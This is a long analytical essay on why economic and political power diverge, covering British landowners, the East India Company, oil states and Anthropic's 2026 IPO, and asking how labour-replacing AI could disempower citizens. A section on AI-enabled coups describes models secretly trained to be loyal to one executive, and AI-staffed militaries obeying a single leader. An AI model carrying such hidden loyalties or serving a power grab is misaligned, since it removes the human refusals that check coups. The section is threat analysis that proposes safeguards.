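| Average gentleman's estate, compared with that of a merchant or industrialist | More than 3 times as large (1810) | 16% smaller (1875) |
| MPs who were baronets or sons of peers | 217, about 33% (1833) | 170, about 26% (1880) |
| Landowners' share of cabinet ministers | 66% (1830–68) | 49% (1886–1914) |

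British landowners kept a leading place in government for about thirty years after they lost their economic lead. By 1875 the average merchant or industrialist was richer than the average gentleman. In 1885 landowners made up only 16 per cent of MPs, but they supplied 27 of the 49 cabinet ministers between 1868 and 1886, and about half of ministers up to the First World War. The political theorist Harold Laski counted aristocrats rather than landowners and found that they first became a minority in cabinets between 1906 and 1916. The House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911, and hereditary peers sat there by right until Parliament removed all but 92 of them in 1999.

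The gap looks smaller among the very richest people. The historian William Rubinstein, in *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*, notes that the great landowners were among the richest men in Britain until the First World War. The Duke of Westminster, who owned much of west London, was worth about £14 million when he died in 1899. Until 1926, British probate valuations also left out most land held in family settlements, so the figure of 7 per cent may be too low. Many of the landowners in late Victorian cabinets were therefore still very rich, though no longer richer than everyone else.

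Changes in the voting system help explain the timing. According to the Conservative peer and historian Lexden, Lord Grey, the prime minister who carried the first great reform in 1832, told the king that it would if anything favour landowners. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reform raised the share of men who could vote from 11.8 to 17.4 per cent. Further reforms raised it to 33 per cent in 1867 and about 55 per cent in 1884. Some historians think these later reforms came partly from fear of revolt. Basu and colleagues expected MPs who owned land to resist reform more than those from trade or finance, because land cannot be moved or hidden from a tax collector.

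Landowners lost control of the Commons only after several reforms in quick succession. The ballot became secret in 1872, an 1883 law limited candidates' spending, and in 1885 Parliament redrew most constituencies, which broke up many of the local networks that had passed seats between relatives. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, η rose while φ fell, and their model predicts that reform will work under those conditions. But farm rents had begun to fall in 1878, so landowners also had less to spend on politics, and the figures are not enough to separate the two causes.

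### Why landowners missed industry

Large landowners were better placed than any other group to pay for the Industrial Revolution. Even in 1880, fewer than 5,000 people owned more than half the land. Yet in one sample of founders of large industrial firms, only 2.3 per cent came from the peerage and gentry, which was slightly more than their 1.4 per cent share of the population but far less than their share of the country's wealth. About 85 per cent came from the middle class, which made up a little under 30 per cent of the population.

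Doepke and Zilibotti explain this by what parents taught their children. A craftsman earned little as an apprentice and much more as a master, so his parents had good reason to teach him to work hard and wait for his reward. A landowner's heir could expect a steady income from rents without working, so his parents taught him to enjoy hunting and music. For centuries, these differences had little effect on the ranking of the classes. When factories began to offer high returns to people who would save and reinvest, the middle class had the habits to take advantage of them that landowners lacked.

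The theory also predicts that the industrialists' heirs will grow fond of leisure, and some evidence suggests that they did. In a study of 1,149 British business leaders, third-generation heirs added to their wealth more slowly than founders had. Landowners had also been reluctant investors well before the factories came. They bought few government bonds and little stock in the East India Company, and many mortgaged their estates to pay for their way of life.

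Landowners may also have stayed out of industry for reasons other than a difference in tastes. Most large estates were entailed, which meant that the owner could not legally sell them or divide them among his children, so he could not sell farmland to buy a cotton mill even if he wanted to. Rents per acre roughly tripled between 1790 and 1878, which gave landowners little reason to invest elsewhere. A gentleman who went into trade might also lose the respect of other gentlemen.

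Doepke and Zilibotti reply that younger sons had no estate to run and still avoided business. Most Cambridge graduates came from landed families, and in the records they cite, none went into banking or business before 1850, while about 60 per cent joined the Church. This is good evidence that landowners did not avoid business simply because they were too busy, but it is weaker evidence about their tastes, because landed families controlled many appointments to parishes, and a comfortable parish may have been the best job a younger son could get.

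Many landowners adapted. Rubinstein points out that peers developed coal mines, docks, railways and city streets on their land, though they usually leased these to others and collected the rent. Some families married into new money. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American heiress who brought him $2.5 million in railway stock. The Sassoons, a Jewish merchant family from Baghdad with businesses in India and China, also married into the English aristocracy.

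Marrying outside the peerage could reduce a family's political influence. Goñi (2022), in *Assortative Matching at the Top of the Distribution*, studied the London Season, the annual round of balls where young aristocrats met. Queen Victoria's mourning for her husband interrupted the Season from 1861 to 1863, and peers' daughters who were of marrying age at the time were more likely to marry commoners. Their brothers were 50 per cent less likely to enter Parliament, according to Axios' *What happened when the rich stopped intermarrying* (2022). This suggests that aristocrats held on to office partly through connections with one another. It does not show how marrying a Vanderbilt affected a family's influence, because most commoners were not rich industrialists.

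### A company that collected taxes

The East India Company went the opposite way, from trade to government. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765, after its soldiers won a series of battles in Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. Those taxes could pay for further conquests, as Talking Points Memo explains. Robert Clive, the Company official who won the grant, told his agents in Britain to buy Company stock before the price rose. By the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

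The East India Company's misrule contributed to the Bengal famine of 1770, in which millions died. Two years later the company was running out of money and asked the British government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in return began to regulate how the company governed. An act of 1784 gave a board of ministers control over the company's political decisions, while shareholders went on collecting dividends. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business twenty years later. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army.

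Parliament took only 19 years to gain authority over the East India Company's policy, but another 74 to take over its government of India. The Company's army was in India, while its directors, shareholders and warehouses were in London, where the army could not protect them. The Company also needed Parliament to renew its charter and the Royal Navy to protect its ships. It had friends in Parliament who, with George III's help, defeated a harsher bill in 1783, but few of the landowners who dominated both houses owned its stock. Company officials who came home rich, called nabobs by the British, bought estates and seats in Parliament, and over the generations their families merged into the aristocracy.

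### What opens and closes a gap

New kinds of asset are the main cause of a gap between wealth and rule, because their owners often don't hold office. The faster the asset grows, the faster the gap opens. A group with a quarter of the old elite's wealth needs about 47 years to catch up if its fortune grows 3 per cent a year faster than the elite's, but about 5 years if it grows 30 per cent faster. British politics took about thirty years to adjust to a change that had been building for most of a century. Anthropic's rise in value in 2026 took months, and the British case gives no evidence that political institutions could adjust that quickly.

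An elite that admits newcomers can close the gap without conflict. Between 1780 and 1880 the Crown created perhaps 400 to 500 peers, of whom only about 20, not counting senior judges, had made their money in middle-class occupations. Businessmen received nearly half of the new peerages between 1880 and 1945. But the House of Lords lost its veto in the middle of this period, so many of them gained a title and a seat without much of the power these once carried.

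Inheritance law can protect an old elite for a long time. British landowners left almost everything to the eldest son, which kept estates large enough to support a political career, and MPs received no salary until 1911. Younger sons became commoners, so Britain had only about 300 peers in 1789, when France had around 250,000 nobles. But the same rules made land hard to sell, which kept many families' wealth in an asset that was about to lose value. Political influence also passed down through families. Van Coppenolle's *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons* found no evidence that MPs who served longer after 1832 were more likely to start a dynasty, possibly because established families left newcomers little room.

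Rulers can close the gap themselves if they can use office to become wealthy. Until about the 1830s, British ministers expected to enrich themselves and their relatives through well-paid posts with no duties, a system that critics called Old Corruption. After reformers ended it, a politician whose rents were falling could no longer restore his fortune by holding office.

The same reform let people govern who had little money and never gained much. Henry Snell, a Labour politician who had started work as a farm labourer, received a peerage in 1931. Life peers hold titles that their children cannot inherit, and fewer than 10 per cent of those created between 1958 and 1989 had wealthy fathers, even by Rubinstein's generous definition of wealth. Many of Britain's rulers since 1945 have come from neither the landowners nor the industrialists, so industrialists did not take over government as the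 landowners declined.

### Whether political power outlasts wealth

The case of British landowners, who had to pay for their own politics, seems to support the common claim that groups rarely keep political power for long once they have lost economic power. But groups that live on taxes or command soldiers have often kept political power longer.

Japan's samurai are probably the strongest counterexample. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, only samurai could hold high office or carry two swords. Most lived on fixed payments of rice from taxes on peasants. By the eighteenth century, many of their lords were deep in debt to the merchants of Osaka, who were far richer than most samurai but had no share in government. In 1705 the shogunate confiscated the fortune of one of those merchants, Yodoya Tatsugoro, after he grew too conspicuous. The gap lasted for well over a century.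 A new government, led mostly by former samurai rather than merchants, ended it by abolishing the rice payments in 1876.

The Prussian Junkers also kept political power for more than twenty years after Weber described them as a class in economic decline. They commanded much of the army, and an outdated map of constituencies kept them strong in Prussia's parliament until defeat in the First World War removed them from power in 1918.

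Examples of armies and clergies in power more often show that people can win power without having been rich than that they can keep it after losing their wealth. The officers who overthrew Egypt's king in 1952 were mostly of modest means, and within months they had limited how much land anyone could own. The army later acquired a large business empire. In Iran, foundations under clerical control took over the property of the shah's family and of many industrialists after the 1979 revolution. In both countries the new rulers began taking control of wealth almost at once, so the gap between wealth and rule was short.

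The Soviet Union is not a counterexample to the claim either, because its officials controlled the country's factories for as long as they ruled. China comes closer to being one. The Communist Party directed nearly the whole economy in 1978, but private companies now employ most urban workers. The party has given up much of its economic control without losing political power, although the state still owns the land and the largest banks. Some party leaders' families have grown rich since. In 2012 The New York Times traced assets worth at least $2.7 billion to relatives of Wen Jiabao, then prime minister, whose family disputed the report.

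## What happens when neither owners nor rulers need workers

A split between owners and rulers helps ordinary people only if at least one side needs their support. In 1831 and 1832, bankers and manufacturers in Birmingham campaigned for parliamentary reform alongside workers, whose numbers made the threat of disorder credible. In Tokugawa Japan, neither the samurai nor the merchants they owed money to wanted peasants as political allies, and the peasants gained no share in government from more than a century of friction between the two groups. But the samurai needed the peasants' rice, and a lord who demanded too much risked a revolt. If AI replaces labour, owners and rulers could stop needing ordinary people's work as well.

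### What people have been able to withhold

Elites have depended on ordinary people for at least five things:

| What elites need | How people can withhold it | What labour-replacing AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Strikes, resignations, emigration | A strike stops little, because machines can do the work |
| Taxes | Evasion, tax revolts | Most revenue comes from the owners of AI |
| Soldiers and police | Desertion, refusing to fire | Drones, robots and automated surveillance need few people |
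| Officials | Delay, leaks, resignation | AI systems handle the files and draft the rules |
| Votes | Backing a rival | Nothing directly, but a loser may find it easier to stay in office |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need their citizens' help. Governments wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff their secret police.

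Losing workers' taxes would probably weaken a government before making it independent of its citizens. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* puts taxes on employment at just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain. If AI put many people out of work, revenue would fall just as more people needed help. The government could do without workers' taxes only once it found a way to tax the owners of AI, who might threaten to leave.

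Soldiers may remain necessary longer than clerks. Drones can watch or bomb a city, but people will still have to repair the drones, search buildings and guard prisoners until robots improve.

Votes depend on people who can enforce the result. A president who loses an election usually leaves because officials would stop obeying him, soldiers might remove him and workers could shut down the economy. If AI systems did all their jobs, fewer people could enforce the constitution, even if its text stayed the same.

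Being needed does not guarantee power, however. Migrants do most of the private-sector work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they cannot vote, and employers can replace those who complain. Workers gain power from being needed only if they can organise and replacements are hard to find. AI could therefore take away much of people's bargaining power well before it can do every job.

### Why elites extended the vote

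*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to the poor, who were likely to tax them, because the poor would not have believed a promise to keep paying them to stay quiet. Such payments would seem cheaper than sharing power, but revolution is a serious threat only at certain times, such as during a depression or after a lost war, and the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. The vote lets the poor set taxes themselves, even in quiet years.

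In their model, each year there is a probability q that the poor can threaten a revolution. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. When the threat appears, the elite can offer the poor money for that year or give them the vote.

Suppose a poor household earns 10 a year, taxes on the rich could pay it another 10, and a revolution would give it 16 a year. These numbers are invented. As in the earlier model of seizure, 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. Democracy is then worth 200 to the household and revolution 160. If the elite keeps power and pays, the household gets 20 this year, but in later years it gets the extra 10 only when the threat returns. The elite's offer is therefore worth:

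20 + 9 × (10 + 10q) = 110 + 90q

The 9 is today's value of receiving 1 a year starting next year. If the threat returns one year in ten, the offer is worth 119, and the household would rather revolt, so the elite extends the vote. If the threat returns eight years in ten, the offer is worth 182, and the elite can buy peace without giving up power. The elite switches from extending the vote to buying peace when q, the chance that the threat returns in a given year, rises above about 0.56.

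This means a strong and permanent workers' movement can make democracy less likely, because it can hold the elite to its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and an early welfare state, but was governed by a Prussian oligarchy until 1918. German men could vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers. Workers were less organised in Britain and France, and the elites there extended the vote.

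The timing of many reforms fits the theory. Riots in Hyde Park came the year before Britain's second Reform Act of 1867, and Sweden's Conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918 amid mass protests and revolutions abroad. British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, partly because of the First World War. The share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900.

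The Reform Act of 1832 fits the basic model less well. Lord Grey said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", but more than four-fifths of men still had no vote after his reform, so the poor could not use elections to secure transfers. In the model, extending the vote so partially achieves nothing. Grey may have split the opposition by satisfying Birmingham's manufacturers and leaving out their working-class allies.

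A rival theory is that politicians extended the vote to win the new voters' support. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Disraeli's Conservatives lost the election after the 1867 reform, which had enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were stronger. Disraeli could have misjudged the voters, but he had little reason to expect the new town voters to support him.

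In this model, the poor have power because they can revolt, whether or not anyone needs their work. Suppose AI ends the household's earnings but makes the country rich enough for taxes to pay it 20 a year, while a revolution would still give it 16. The elite's offer of transfers is now worth 20 + 180q, so the household prefers it to revolution only if the threat returns in at least nearly eight years out of ten. People who live entirely on transfers therefore have more reason to insist on the vote. But if automated police make revolt hopeless, the elite need not offer transfers or the vote, and the household may get nothing.

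Most people in rich countries already have the vote, so for them the question is whether an elite could take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it can't, because excluding people again would be difficult once they have formed parties. But the Southern US states had taken the vote from most black men by about 1900, and AI could make doing so easier.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine put more weight on work in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI would first remove the financial reason. Companies would stop hiring once AI was cheaper, and governments would collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies and their customers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average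 member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see a large rise in that share as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

A government in that position would gain little revenue by educating people. In Drago and Laine's example, most parents might still want a human to teach their children, but the government would have less reason to fund schools and the parents would have no wages to pay for them. Companies might not need these families as customers either, because they could sell chips, energy and land to one another, to governments and to rich people with plans for Mars.

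This argument leaves out voting. In a working democracy, a politician who closed the schools would lose the next election, however little revenue the pupils would bring in. The curse therefore takes hold only if elections also stop constraining governments.

In a later essay in the series, Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't settle everything, because culture and institutions change slowly, but they expect competition between states to wear down this resistance. They borrow a historical example from Morgan MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and power then spread more widely. If AI gives an advantage to states that spend on machines and neglect people, more generous states might have to copy them or lose.

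Great wealth would weaken this pressure. If a country spends 20 per cent of its output on supporting people and the economy grows tenfold, the same support would cost 2 per cent, and a rival that spent nothing would gain only a small advantage. Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, and that people without power should not count on staying comfortable. Even so, a very rich state could easily afford to support its people, so if it abandoned them, the main reason would probably be that its rulers did not care about them.

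### How a state could stop depending on citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe how elections could become ineffective without anyone planning it. Officials adopt AI because it is fast and cheap, does not take bribes, has no political base of its own, and is being adopted by rival states. Politicians then turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The law may become so complicated that people can understand it only with AI's help. Automated police also learn to predict and prevent protests.

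At first, life could improve for many people, with less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are well off but no longer have much influence over their government. In what they call absolute disempowerment, the state comes to treat people as a nuisance or a security risk, and people struggle to keep basic freedoms.

Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the most popular remedy, taxing AI and paying everyone an income. This would reverse the current relationship, in which governments depend on citizens for money. A government could then threaten to stop a critic's payments. Some schemes for sharing AI income would reduce this risk by giving people assets of their own.

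*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while human institutions erode. This assumption may not hold, because AI companies need a working electricity grid and courts that enforce contracts. If institutions decayed badly enough, investment in AI would presumably stop. But citizens could lose influence without damage to the institutions that AI companies rely on. China, for example, builds data centres on a large scale without competitive elections.

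### Coups without accomplices

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a Prussian official, and rebel troops took over Berlin and declared a new government. Workers began a general strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and he fled after four days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace the people whose refusal stops attempts like Kapp's. A head of state could fill the army and the ministries with AI systems that obey only him. An AI company's chief executive could secretly train models to be loyal to him and sell them to the army. A small group could also keep for itself models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

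A secret loyalty could give an owner the armed support that the detained Saudi princes lacked, and let him remove the rulers by force.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no small group controls the best models. One difficulty appeared in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, where appeals judges worried that Claude might fail during an operation. An army could have the same worry about a model trained to refuse illegal orders, even though the army already expects its soldiers to refuse them.

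Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on what would-be dictators have needed in the past. But a coup does not require full automation. Kapp might have lasted longer if he could have kept the ministries and the central bank running with a few hundred loyal people and good software.

### What oil has done to democracy

Countries that live on oil are the nearest real example of governments that do not need most of their people's work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government gets most of its money from an asset such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The usual explanation is that rulers use the money to keep taxes low and reward their supporters.

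Oil producers may be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their earlier history. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule these out by following the same countries over time, using data from 1800 onward. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They thought resources might have harmed democracy in only eight of 53 countries that relied heavily on them.

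Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 per person are counted as oil producers. Many of Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved further toward democracy.

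Andersen and Ross attribute this to a change in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies known as the Seven Sisters kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and their own revenues soared.

Their result holds for any break between 1982 and 1990, so it does not depend on a convenient choice of year. But only eleven countries in the data were significant oil producers in 1960 and remained so, and six of them are on the Persian Gulf. The countries without oil include many in Latin America and Eastern Europe that became democracies after 1980 for other reasons, such as the collapse of Soviet power. Oil probably helped autocrats survive in this period, but the comparison may exaggerate how much.

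Most of this research is also about whether autocracies become democratic, while people in rich countries mainly want to know whether democracies survive. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

Norway is the best-known of these. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press, long before it found oil. The public fund that invests its oil money is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so Norwegian governments still need people to work and pay taxes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but not what happens to a democracy that no longer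 needs its workers.

Oil-rich autocracies also differ widely in how they treat their people. In work quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

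Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the 1970s, and he and most other Gulf monarchs built welfare states to keep their people loyal. The Gulf monarchies look like the case in Acemoglu and Robinson's model where a lasting threat of revolt leads rulers to make transfers to the population without granting it the vote. Drago and Laine doubt that such bargains would survive labour-replacing AI, because a ruler with automated surveillance and drones would have less to fear from rebels.

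### When the money goes to private owners first

In most rentier states, oil income goes straight to the government, whereas income from AI goes first to private companies and the government has to tax it. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to protect autocrats only when governments captured the profits, AI may do less than oil did to free rulers from depending on their citizens, as long as private owners keep most of the income.

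The comparison works better for some countries than for others. The Seven Sisters were foreign companies that took most of the profits out of the countries where they drilled. Many countries will buy AI from foreign companies and may collect little tax on it. In the United States, by contrast, the owners are residents who fund campaigns and can vote. If the government relied on taxes from a few AI companies, it would not need workers' money, but it would depend heavily on those companies staying profitable. Dorrell warns that its decisions could then serve a narrower group of corporate interests. The owners would gain the structural power that workers had lost, and the separation between owners and rulers might not help anyone else.

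A government could avoid depending on the owners by taking over the companies, as oil-producing countries did in the 1970s. It would then look much more like a rentier state. Citizens would face one powerful group instead of two, but it would control both the money and the police.

Private ownership may leave the public some bargaining power. Owners who fear that rulers will seize their property could want courts and elections that restrain those rulers, and rulers who fear the owners could seek popular support against them. But each side would have to value the public's support more than a deal with the other, and AI that replaces workers would make that support less useful. The public's chances would be better while elections still decided who commanded the automated army.

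### People who already live on transfers

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people who do not work, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They think nothing rules out such payments continuing indefinitely. If a rich citizen evades his taxes today, other taxpayers in effect punish him by funding the courts that pursue him. Owners of AI could keep paying for everyone else in the same way, each knowing that the rest would act against anyone who stopped.

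The strongest reason to doubt that people need economic value to eat is that people with little of it can still keep government support. In 2025 the British government tried to make its main disability benefit harder to get, but had to abandon the change after its own members of Parliament revolted. The people affected had little economic leverage, and many could not have gone on strike.

But today's taxpayers and voters are mostly workers or retired workers. A forty-year-old nurse may support pensions because she expects to grow old and would otherwise have to support her parents. She may support disability benefits because an accident could stop her working too. Both are partly insurance that workers buy for themselves, and a person who owns a billion dollars' worth of robots does not need it. Trammell and Ho themselves say that a shock, or a new bargain among the wealthy, could upset an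 arrangement that relied on owners' cooperation.

Foreign aid is a harder test of generosity, because the recipients cannot vote in the donor country and its taxpayers seldom expect to need aid themselves. Rich countries gave about 0.3 per cent of their national income in 2024, and the United States closed its main aid agency the following year. People will probably treat their fellow citizens better than strangers abroad. And if output grew a hundredfold, 0.3 per cent of it would equal 30 per cent of today's output. That could support everyone in reasonable comfort, but the recipients would have no say in whether the support continued.

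### How much ground workers have lost so far

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported that December. It added that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, so it is lower than broader measures such as the roughly 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues use.

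AI explains at most part of the decline in the workers' share of income, because that share had been falling for decades before AI could have had much effect. It can also fall without anyone losing a job, if profits grow faster than wages. Employees still receive about half of the country's income (49.6 per cent), and neither the government nor most companies could do without them.

Young workers may be losing ground sooner. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers, and the gap could partly reflect other changes, such as a slump in hiring by technology companies. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022,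 but it detected no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that some young Canadians would have struggled to find work even without AI.

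## Who gains when humans own the AI

Economists disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated, but the gains to its owners are easier to measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* that each of the company's seven founders held shares worth about $20 billion the day after it went public in November 2026. Thousands of employees had also become very rich. How much everyone else benefits will depend on what governments do with gains like these, and therefore on who controls those governments.

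### Who holds AI's value now

Anthropic's two largest outside owners have no votes. Amazon and Google together hold 28 per cent of the company, all of it in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The founders own less than either of them but control the company through a special share, as figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) show:

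| Holder | Share of the company | Value at the $83 offer price | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion | None |
| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion | None |
| Seven founders | 12.6% | $139 billion | 50.1% |

These holdings imply that the whole company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, far less than the $1.75 trillion the Associated Press reported after the first day. The higher figure probably includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to staff and to lenders who can convert their loans into shares.

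Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it takes charge only once enough founders have left.

Amazon and Google don't need votes to profit from Anthropic. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon therefore keeps a fee on the sale and also receives what Anthropic pays to rent its computers.

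Much of that rent ends up with chip makers. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on sales of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, or 56 cents per dollar of sales (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). It returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders that quarter. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent, according to the economist Philip Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If ownership of Nvidia followed the same pattern, the richest 1 per cent received about $15 billion and the poorer half about $280 million, or less than $2 each.

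OpenAI was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion by November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Some of its owners are also its suppliers. In February it announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

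Users also gain, though their gains are harder to measure. Trammell notes that railways mostly enriched the people who could now ship goods cheaply, rather than the engineers or owners who built the lines. If AI follows this pattern, most of the benefit will go to its users. But a user needs something to sell or money to spend, and someone who had only their labor to sell might have neither.

Governments have received relatively little so far. The United States doesn't tax a rise in a share's price until the owner sells the share. Each Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, so the government can tax the gain on those, but it collects nothing yet on the $20 billion of shares that each kept. If the founders give most of those shares to charity, as they have pledged, it may never collect much on them.

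### Four ways that owners and rulers can share power

If AI replaces human labour and most income begins as the profit of companies like these, where the money goes next depends on whether the owners or the rulers can overrule the other.

If owners dominate rulers, profits reach shareholders with little tax taken out, and everyone else gets only what the owners have a reason to give. People might still be able to bargain with information that owners need. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users negotiate together over the information that AI developers take from them. The payments would not depend on any tax. But these bargaining groups might break competition law unless the government exempted them, and owners who controlled the government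 could block the exemption. The groups would also have leverage only as long as developers needed new information from people.

If rulers dominate owners, companies earn the same profits but then lose much of them to taxes, forced sales of shares or seizure. The money goes to whoever keeps the rulers in office. In a working democracy that means voters, while a dictator may need only his army and police. The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests that fear of revolt can make even an autocrat share his income, so what the public receives depends on elections or on its ability to threaten revolt.

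Owners and rulers could also become one group. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which competing governments give AI companies special legal treatment, the companies absorb much of the economy, and security worries then lead the state to bring them into its military and intelligence system. A tax on AI would then mostly move money around within the same group. Carvalho expects such an elite to have no incentive to support a basic income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and sees competition policy as a critical way to avoid it. The policy would have to come before the merger, because the merged group would be unlikely to break itself up. After a merger, the public's best hope might be a split within the group that led one faction to seek popular support.

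The last possibility is that owners and rulers check each other under law. Courts stop officials from taking property at will, and limits on monopolies and political spending stop owners from buying them. Shareholders keep what is left after taxes set by an elected legislature, and the public can vote for a larger share. This is closest to how rich democracies work now, but checks between two elites help the public only if the public chooses the rulers. Eighteenth-century England had a Parliament that restrained the king, but landowners filled it and few other people could vote.

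### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the tax rate. The numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. National income is 100, and capital's share of it rises from 40 to 80. The poorer half of the population owns 2 per cent of the capital. The government taxes income from capital at a rate τ and divides the revenue equally among everyone, so the poorer half receives half of it. If total capital income is K, the poorer half gets:

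K × [0.02 × (1 − τ) + 0.5 × τ]

The part with 0.02 is what these people keep from their own capital, and the part with 0.5 is their transfer.

| Capital's share | Tax rate | Own capital income after tax | Transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 0.72 | 2.00 | 2.72 |
| 40 | 40% | 0.48 | 8.00 | 8.48 |
| 80 | 10% | 1.44 | 4.00 | 5.44 |
| 80 | 40% | 0.96 | 16.00 | 16.96 |

Once capital's share is 80, raising the tax from 10 to 40 per cent gives the poorer half another 11.52, bringing it to 16.96. Doubling its holdings while the tax stays at 10 per cent would add only 1.44. The politically chosen tax rate therefore matters far more to the poorer half than what it owns. To reach 16.96 with a 10 per cent tax, it would have to own 18 per cent of all capital, nine times its present holding.

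The table leaves out wages, which fall from 60 to 20. Suppose the poorer half earns a quarter of them. If the tax stays at 10 per cent, the poorer half's total income drops from 17.72 to 10.44. The government would have to raise the tax to about 29 per cent to make up the loss, unless national income grew by about 70 per cent. Labour-replacing AI could well bring that much growth, so the poorer half might end up with more money but a much smaller share of the total.

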